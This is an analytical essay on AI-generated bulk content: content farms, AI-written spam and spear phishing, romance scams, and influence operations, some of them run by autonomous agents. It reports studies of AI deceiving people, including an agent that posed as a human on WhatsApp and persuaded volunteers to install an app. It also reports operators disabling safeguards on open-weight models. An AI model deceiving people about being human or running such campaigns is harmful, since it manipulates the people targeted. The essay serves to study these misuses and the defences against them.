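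Facebook had an earlier version of this business that used images instead of articles. DiResta and Goldstein found that Facebook's Feed was showing unlabelled AI-generated images to people who didn't follow the Pages that posted them. Some Pages sent viewers to outside websites, probably for the advertising revenue, and others tried to sell products that didn't exist. The study documents how this worked in 2023 and early 2024, but it doesn't measure what share of Facebook's content came from such Pages. Later reporting in 404 Media's *AI Slop* series describes spammers who made money from the Los Angeles fires and other disasters, and compares the method to a "brute force attack" on recommendation algorithms. The comparison fits because a spammer who posts enough images doesn't need to know which ones will succeed.

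### What advertisers and platforms have done

Advertisers can reduce *v*, the revenue from a successful page. Many farms depend on programmatic advertising, in which software places advertisements regardless of the site's quality. In October 2025 a farm called News 24 published a false story that Coca-Cola had threatened to drop its Super Bowl sponsorship over the choice of half-time performer. Coca-Cola doesn't sponsor the Super Bowl, but the story still carried advertisements for Expedia, AT&T and other large brands. NewsGuard had earlier found 141 major brands advertising on such sites over two months.

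Brands can now use NewsGuard's list on ad-buying platforms such as The Trade Desk to avoid these sites before bidding for advertising space. Using the list is optional, and NewsGuard has to keep updating it because operators can open new sites cheaply. NewsGuard has not published figures on how much revenue the farms have lost.

Search engines and social networks can reduce *p* by ranking farms lower. This could be more effective, because an article that nobody sees earns nothing from any advertiser. The Brown Brothers case is consistent with that, but it concerns one company that journalists had already exposed. Only the companies that sell or release models could directly raise *c*, the cost of production, and doing so would raise it for every legitimate publisher too.

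### Spam and phishing

Email offers better measurements than the web because security companies keep the messages they block. Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, analysed hundreds of thousands of malicious and unsolicited emails that the security company Barracuda detected between February 2022 and April 2025. Nobody can know for certain whether a model wrote a particular email. But people almost certainly wrote those sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the researchers used these to measure their three detectors' false alarm rates. Using the most precise detector, they estimated that models wrote at least 51% of the spam and 14% of the business email compromise attacks in April 2025.

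The gap between the two makes economic sense. Spammers benefit most from text that is cheap to produce, because they send many messages that are each worth little. Someone who wants a finance director to approve a large transfer can justify spending an hour on the email.

The 51% is a share of spam, so it doesn't show that the amount of spam grew. Spammers sent bulk email long before ChatGPT, and the share could have risen this much even if they had only changed how they wrote it. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that the machine-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than the human-written ones, but conveyed no more urgency. Some were reworded variants of one message, much like the paraphrasing in political campaigns, and attackers seem to use them to test what gets past filters and attracts clicks. The sample also leaves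 out every email that Barracuda failed to detect.

Two trials tested whether AI can personalise phishing in bulk, and their results differ on how well it compares with people. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) sent emails to 101 volunteers. Their tool searched the web for information about each person and used it to write a message. Of those who received a fully automated email, 54% clicked the link, the same as for emails by human experts and compared with 12% for ordinary phishing emails.

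In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger trial with 7,741 staff at a German university. The click rate was 10.0% for AI-personalised emails, 24.2% for 100 emails that a researcher had personalised by hand, and about 4% for generic emails, whether a person or a model had written them.

The studies' conditions explain much of the difference in click rates. Heiding and colleagues used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and recruited people who expected marketing emails and had given their affiliation and field, which made the web search easier. Czybik and colleagues started with only email addresses, used smaller models on their own hardware, and had to warn staff beforehand that a phishing exercise was coming. Their click rate is probably closer to what a cautious workforce would produce, though a criminal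 with a better model could expect a higher one.

In Czybik and colleagues' study, personalised emails did less than twice as well as generic emails sent to similar people. Their claim that personalisation almost tripled the click rate overstates its effect, because they could personalise emails only for staff with information online, while most of the generic emails went to staff without any. When they sent generic emails to small groups of staff who did have information online, between 3.3% and 7.6% clicked, or about 6% on average. The staff with the most extensive profiles clicked least, apparently because the models paraphrased a long profile into something vague.

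Even so, AI emails are much cheaper and faster to produce. Each one cost less than three cents and took about 45 seconds, compared with seven minutes by hand. Each click therefore cost roughly 30 cents with the AI emails and took almost half an hour of skilled work with the manual ones. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation can make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times more profitable. However, a click is only the first step towards stealing money, and neither trial measured theft.

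Defenders can also use language models to detect phishing. In the university trial, the commercial spam filter flagged one of the 3,949 emails it was tested on. But when Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge 381 emails, it identified 97.25% of the phishing messages and flagged no legitimate ones.

### Romance scams

Romance scams are a harder test of automation because most of the work comes after the first reply. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations in Southeast Asia, many of them trafficking victims whom the gangs had forced to take part. The workers sent large numbers of opening messages, such as texts supposedly sent to a wrong number, and quickly dropped anyone who seemed poor or sceptical. They then built trust with the rest over weeks or months. Senior staff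 took over to get victims to invest in a fraudulent cryptocurrency platform.

In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff did the scripted chatting that comes before the request for money. This chatting is the handling cost *h* in the example above.

All 34 insiders asked about AI from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it to polish their tone, translate, and draft replies from the chat history. A minority described early attempts at mass production, such as generating unique opening messages or having one worker run several conversations at once. None described a model conducting the whole relationship. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to a model. Falling model prices or police raids on the compounds could therefore shift scam operations from forced labour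 towards AI.

To test whether a model could do the trust-building, Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers chat on WhatsApp with two partners for a week, at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers believed both partners were human, but one was an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The researchers gave the agent typing delays, small mistakes and a memory of earlier days. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded ten volunteers (46%), and the human partners persuaded four (18%). The volunteers also reported significantly more trust in the agent than in the human partners.

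This is good evidence that a model can sustain a friendly relationship for a week without most people noticing, but much weaker evidence that a model would outperform real scammers. The human partners were university employees with six hours of training, who lacked the experience and fear of punishment of workers in a scam compound. The two partners also recommended different apps, and installing a free app is a much smaller commitment than handing over savings.

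### Is content farming misuse?

Content farming is less clearly misuse than fraud is. Marchal and colleagues class fraud as an adversarial goal but describe profit and reach as "not inherently adversarial", because people can pursue them without intending harm.

For 404 Media, the paper's most interesting observation is that such uses often break no terms of service. The site itself concluded that if the people flooding the internet mostly follow the tools' rules, they are using the tools as intended and the flood is "a feature, not a bug". People who fill Facebook with generated images may sometimes break Facebook's rules, but not those of the image generators. The site also objected that the paper includes an appeal to policymakers, researchers, industry and civil society for help, but no discussion of Google's own part in building and promoting such tools.

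Marchal et al. (2024) and 404 Media largely agree about what is happening but not about who is responsible. Content farming fits the study's broad definition of misuse. But calling it "misuse" suggests that the user is at fault, and 404 Media has a point that this is an odd description when a company sells fast, cheap writing and a customer buys it for that purpose.

The objection is strongest for a site that openly publishes accurate but dull machine-written summaries, where any harm comes from crowding out better material. The objection is much weaker for the farms described above. NewsGuard counts only sites that hide their use of AI, and Brown Brothers Media gave its invented authors false credentials. That would be deceptive even in a single article, so rules against fake credentials and plagiarism could apply to such publishers regardless of how many articles they publish.

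## Bulk content for persuasion: influence operations

Changing opinions with mass-produced content is harder than running a content farm, which profits from readers who open a page even if it doesn't influence them.

Marchal and colleagues list two strategies that use bulk content to persuade, and both combine scaling with sockpuppeting. In astroturfing, invented people fake grassroots support for a cause or opposition to it. In covert advertising, invented people make a product look popular. Scaling was coded only 5 times among the 66 tactic codings for opinion manipulation, but some of the study's other examples also look like bulk persuasion, such as the fake accounts that defended the United Arab Emirates' presidency of a climate summit. Consultants for a Philadelphia sheriff used AI to invent favourable news stories for her campaign website, a case the study treats as image cultivation.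 The study mentions state-run content farms only in a remark about profit, citing a report on Chinese operations aimed at Taiwan's elections and the Hong Kong protests.

### When every message is unique

Before generative AI, large-scale astroturfing usually relied on copied text. Only 6% of the 2017 comments on net neutrality were unique, so anyone with the full set could expose the manipulation by counting duplicates, without judging whether each comment was sincere.

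A language model can word every comment differently. If generating a comment costs a hundredth of a cent, eight million comments, about as many as the organised campaign against net neutrality submitted, would cost $800. Searching for duplicates would find nothing, so the agency would have to investigate the senders instead. It could check whether the names belong to real people, whether thousands of comments came from one internet address, and whether the supposed authors remember writing them. These checks can work, but they are slower, and an agency can contact only a small sample of eight million people.

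The argument for concern about influence operations extends this from public comments to public opinion. It has five premises:

1. AI lowers the cost of each item.
2. The output passes as human.
3. Operators use the saving to produce more.
4. More output reaches more people.
5. Reaching people changes what they think or do.

The argument needs all five, and the evidence gets weaker further down the list.

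### Cost and quality

Influence operations used to need a lot of labour, but a language model can write 1,000 short posts in minutes. Russia's Internet Research Agency had a team of 400 people at the time of the 2016 US election and published almost 1,000 items a week at its height, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. That is two or three items per person per week, although the items included blogs and memes as well as short comments, and the staff also ran 470 pages, accounts and groups.

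Lower costs can also bring in new operators. C. Shawn Eib of Alethea, a company that detects disinformation, said in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that generative AI had made entry cheap enough for many more firms to offer such services. Total propaganda could then grow even if no existing operator produced more.

Models could write convincing propaganda years ago. Stanford HAI's *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* describes an experiment in which Americans read either articles from real foreign influence campaigns or articles by GPT-3. The researchers concluded that foreign actors could use AI to generate persuasive propaganda. Current models are far better than GPT-3. In *Full Spectrum Propaganda Explained*, an interview from Georgetown's McCourt School of Public Policy, DiResta and Goldstein contrast older fake accounts, which often misused slang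 or copied material, with AI text that can suit a particular community.

Operators don't always use this ability well. The analytics company Graphika examined nine ongoing operations and found that all of them had increasingly adopted generative AI, but NBC News' *Large online propaganda campaigns are flooding the internet with 'AI slop'* (2025) reports that they often used it badly. The fact that AI output can pass as human therefore doesn't mean that a typical operation's output does.

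### Whether operators produce more

The most direct evidence that operators produce more with AI comes from a single website, DCWeekly.org, which Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied in *Generative propaganda*. Journalists at the BBC and researchers at Clemson University had exposed the site in December 2023 as part of a Russian-backed network. Wack and colleagues compared nearly 23,000 articles from before and after the site's operators began using AI. Output doubled, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*, and the articles remained as persuasive as before.

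A before-and-after comparison of one site can't rule out other causes of the increase, such as a larger budget. AI cuts the cost of drafting an article by much more than half, so if drafting had been the only limit, output should have far more than doubled. Either something else limited the operators, or they had little use for more articles.

Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* reports a different pattern on social media. The contractor trained machine learning models to find inauthentic pro-Russia and pro-China accounts on X, and compared their activity in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The number of posts these accounts made halved over this period, while the number of accounts fluctuated between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country, with no major increase. But among pro-Russia accounts, the share of original posts with images more than quadrupled, and the median number of languages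 rose from two to six. Both groups posted more slowly, and more of the pro-Russia accounts went quiet for a long stretch each day, as if their users were asleep. Two Six concludes that the operators are probably using AI to improve their content rather than to post more of it.

This is strong evidence against a general flood, but it covers only one platform. Two Six also left out "burner" accounts that exist to share a single narrative, which are an obvious use for mass-produced text. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) mentions that X has taken down a network of 200,000 accounts, so networks can be far larger than Two Six's totals, though their size doesn't show whether AI ran them.

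Both findings may be right because websites and social media accounts face different incentives. A site like DCWeekly can publish as much as its operators like, and each new page is another chance for someone to find the site. An account on X that posts too often looks like a bot and may get suspended.

### Whether more output reaches more people

In Two Six's data, the typical account received one like, share or other engagement for every 3 to 50 posts. Each year, however, about 15 pro-Russia accounts with tens of thousands of followers averaged 17 to 22 engagements per post, about 50 to 1,100 times the typical rate. Adding one such account would therefore draw more engagement than adding 50 typical ones that posted just as often. In 2026, 72% of the popular accounts' posts contained original content, compared with 10% across all the inauthentic accounts.

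In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* announced a ban on accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes an elaborate front with research papers, a "sovereignty index" favorable to Russia, and a list of experts, at least three of whom had never heard of the institute. The operators used ChatGPT to write posts for X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. Most posts got few views. OpenAI placed the operation at the low end of level three on the six-level Breakout Scale, which measures an influence operation's reach. Operations at that level are active on several platforms and show some signs of reaching real audiences.

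In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covered one Russian and one Iranian operation. The Russian one ran a front in Latin America called the Social Research Center, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. OpenAI rated it Category 5, the highest rating of any operation it had disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Yet its operators mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the centre published appeared to be original research by local employees who didn't know they were working for Russians.

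The Iranian operation invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). It also posted comments in bulk. OpenAI compared the campaigns, and those that placed false stories in established news outlets appeared to have reached more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). A new fake account has to find the readers that a newspaper already has. A small team could write a hundred articles without AI, so volume is unlikely to explain the difference.

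Some of the claimed successes come from reports that operators wrote to their superiors, and the operators had an obvious reason to exaggerate. OpenAI's comparison is more trustworthy because the company investigated the campaigns' impact itself.

### Whether reach changes minds

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They pointed out that misinformation was already abundant and that a small minority of people consumed most of it, largely because they wanted it. On this view, demand and distribution limit how far misinformation spreads, so producing more of it mostly adds content that nobody reads. Two Six's engagement figures and the Burke Institute's low view counts both fit this view well.

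The lack of human demand for bulk content might not matter if its intended readers include search engines and AI assistants, which read far more than any person does. *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, August 2026) describes an apparent attempt to influence these systems. A marketing firm acting for Israel's government invented a US think tank, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, and put out over 100 reports under its name in just over a week. It is unclear whether the reports changed any answers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* documents Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeating false claims about James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas. But those claims came from a single fake video, so the case shows that AI tools can repeat planted falsehoods, not that planting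 them requires bulk content.

Another reply is that propaganda can succeed without changing anyone's beliefs. Clemson researchers studied a Russian campaign, Storm-1516, and followed its invented stories about Ukraine's president through social media and into Google searches. In Jackson and Hendrix's summary, the researchers think Russian operations now rarely try to change what people believe and instead try to change what they talk about. If that is the aim, surveys of belief will miss the effect. Repetition may also affect what people think others believe, as Dash and colleagues found with AI-paraphrased messages.

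In the experiments where AI propaganda persuaded people, participants read the article because a researcher asked them to. These experiments show what happens after someone pays attention, but not how many people would pay attention in a crowded feed. The Internet Research Agency's posts reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook, yet even its effect is still disputed. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) concludes that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but that their influence on public opinion remains in question.

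Simon, Altay and Mercier therefore still have the stronger argument about volume alone. Their argument is weaker when an operator wants to fake a consensus or feed content to an AI assistant, because having many items helps with both even if few people read any one of them.

### Campaigns run by AI agents

The operations above used AI as a writing tool. In September 2026, Frenkel, Tan and Volz reported in The New York Times (*Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*) that Iran, China and groups in Israel had gone further by building AI agents, programs that can operate software and complete tasks on their own. Hundreds of agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, then filled them with false posts about politics and current events. US officials said it was one of the first times that agents based on Chinese models had handled every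 stage of a campaign, including coordinating messages between accounts.

Marchal et al. (2024) had little evidence for the model-run networks they described. The new reports provide some, mostly from anonymous officials. Meta separately reported in August seeing Iranian and Israeli campaigns experimenting with AI, which it called a "technically significant development", but gave no details.

The officials and researchers also considered the campaigns crude. A syndicated version of the article, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), describes Iranian accounts that posed as ordinary Americans in major cities, tagged journalists and politicians, and posted memes and criticism of the Republican Party. The accounts had nearly 80,000 followers in the first half of 2026. If those followers were real people, that is a meaningful audience, but it is small for a country of over 300 million,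 and followers don't see every post.

Investigators traced one of the Israeli campaigns to IntelEye, a company in Tel Aviv. Its agents commented on Israel's upcoming election and posted both for and against Benjamin Netanyahu, the prime minister. In the Jerusalem Post's *NYT*, co-founder Maor Sellek said that IntelEye doesn't run influence campaigns and was doing defensive research. He said the company bought 10,000 accounts, only about 1,000 worked, and the agents' comments were not very successful. Sellek had good reason to play down the results, and posting on both sides could fit either a test or an attempt to inflame an argument. But if his numbers are right, about nine in ten accounts were useless before the agents wrote anything, a problem that mass-produced text didn't solve.

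Two Six found no sign that pro-Russia or pro-China operators on X were widely using agents to create accounts. This is consistent with the Times's reporting, since a few early campaigns on several platforms would hardly show up in totals for one platform.

The most lasting change may be the use of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. The agents ran on such models, and in most cases the operators had switched off the safeguards. OpenAI could disrupt the Burke Institute's operators because their requests passed through its servers. It could also see the other accounts described in the OpenAI *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), which asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware has no account for the developer to close and leaves no record with the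 developer. Company reports will therefore tend to miss these operators, which makes them a less useful guide to how common such campaigns are.

Social media companies can still act against fake accounts, because whatever model runs an account, it has to get onto a platform such as Instagram or X. But this is getting harder. Kyle Crichton, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told the Times that agents can look more like human users.

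### Harm without persuasion

Bulk content can do damage even if nobody believes it. Writing to a legislator used to take some effort, so a large number of letters showed that people cared about an issue. Kreps and Kriner warn in a Brookings article that language models weaken this signal. Their earlier experiment found that legislators answered AI-written letters almost as often as human-written ones. Legislators who learn this have good reason to give all their mail less weight, which most hurts constituents who write their own letters.

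Kreps and Kriner suggest that legislators rely more on polls and town meetings. These are reasonable substitutes for letters when measuring opinion on a known issue, but a poll covers only the questions somebody thought to include. Constituents can write to a legislator about a problem that nobody in the office had heard of.

Marchal and colleagues also worry about a general loss of trust. They describe cases of the "liar's dividend", in which prominent people dismiss unfavourable evidence as AI-generated, such as an Indian politician who called scandalous audio clips deepfakes. Someone could likewise dismiss a real wave of public comments as the work of bots. The researchers give examples of this problem but don't measure it, so we can't tell from their study how much of the distrust comes from bulk content and how much from a few famous fakes.

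### The proposed remedies

Marchal et al. (2024) discuss three kinds of remedy for misuse in general: prebunking, detection, and limits on what models can do or how people may use them. All three are harder to apply to bulk content than to a single fake.

Prebunking means teaching people about a manipulation technique before they encounter it. It suits deceptions that a reader can recognise, such as a celebrity promising to double their money, but scaling can't be recognised from one ordinary comment. Prebunking could still teach people that a hundred similar opinions online are weak evidence of what the public thinks. This might counter the effect on perceived agreement that Dash and colleagues measured, but people would also discount a hundred sincere opinions.

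Detection has a similar drawback. Kreps and Kriner reported in 2023 that software could identify machine-written text with close to 90% accuracy. Suppose an office receives 10,000 letters, of which a model wrote 1,000, and the software is right 90% of the time for both AI and human letters. It catches 900 of the AI letters but also flags 900 of the 9,000 human ones, so people wrote half of the flagged letters themselves. Many real constituents also use a chatbot to help them write, and an office that filtered out their letters would ignore people it wants to hear from. Watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that mark text as AI-generated, would cause fewer false alarms, but someone running an open-weight model can leave them out.

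Looking for coordinated accounts works better than judging individual texts, because operators find it harder to disguise the behaviour of a whole network. Two Six's models had an average precision of 86%, so about one in seven accounts they flagged was a mistake. That is good enough to study trends, but a platform that used the models to suspend accounts automatically would silence a lot of real people.

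Marchal and colleagues suggest restricting specific capabilities when the risk of misuse is high and other measures are insufficient. This could work for sexual imagery, where a developer can block a recognisable kind of output. But astroturfing needs only short, plausible opinions, and a model that couldn't write those would be useless for most legitimate purposes. Limits on use are more promising, since a company can investigate an account that asks for 500 comments in the voices of 500 different residents, though these limits apply only to models the company hosts.

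For public comments and constituent mail, the most reliable defence may be to verify the sender, not whether AI wrote the text. An agency can require a confirmed email address or contact a random sample of senders, as Southern California's air quality agency tried to do. If 60 of 100 people who reply say they know nothing about the letter sent in their name, the agency has evidence of false attribution without using an AI detector.
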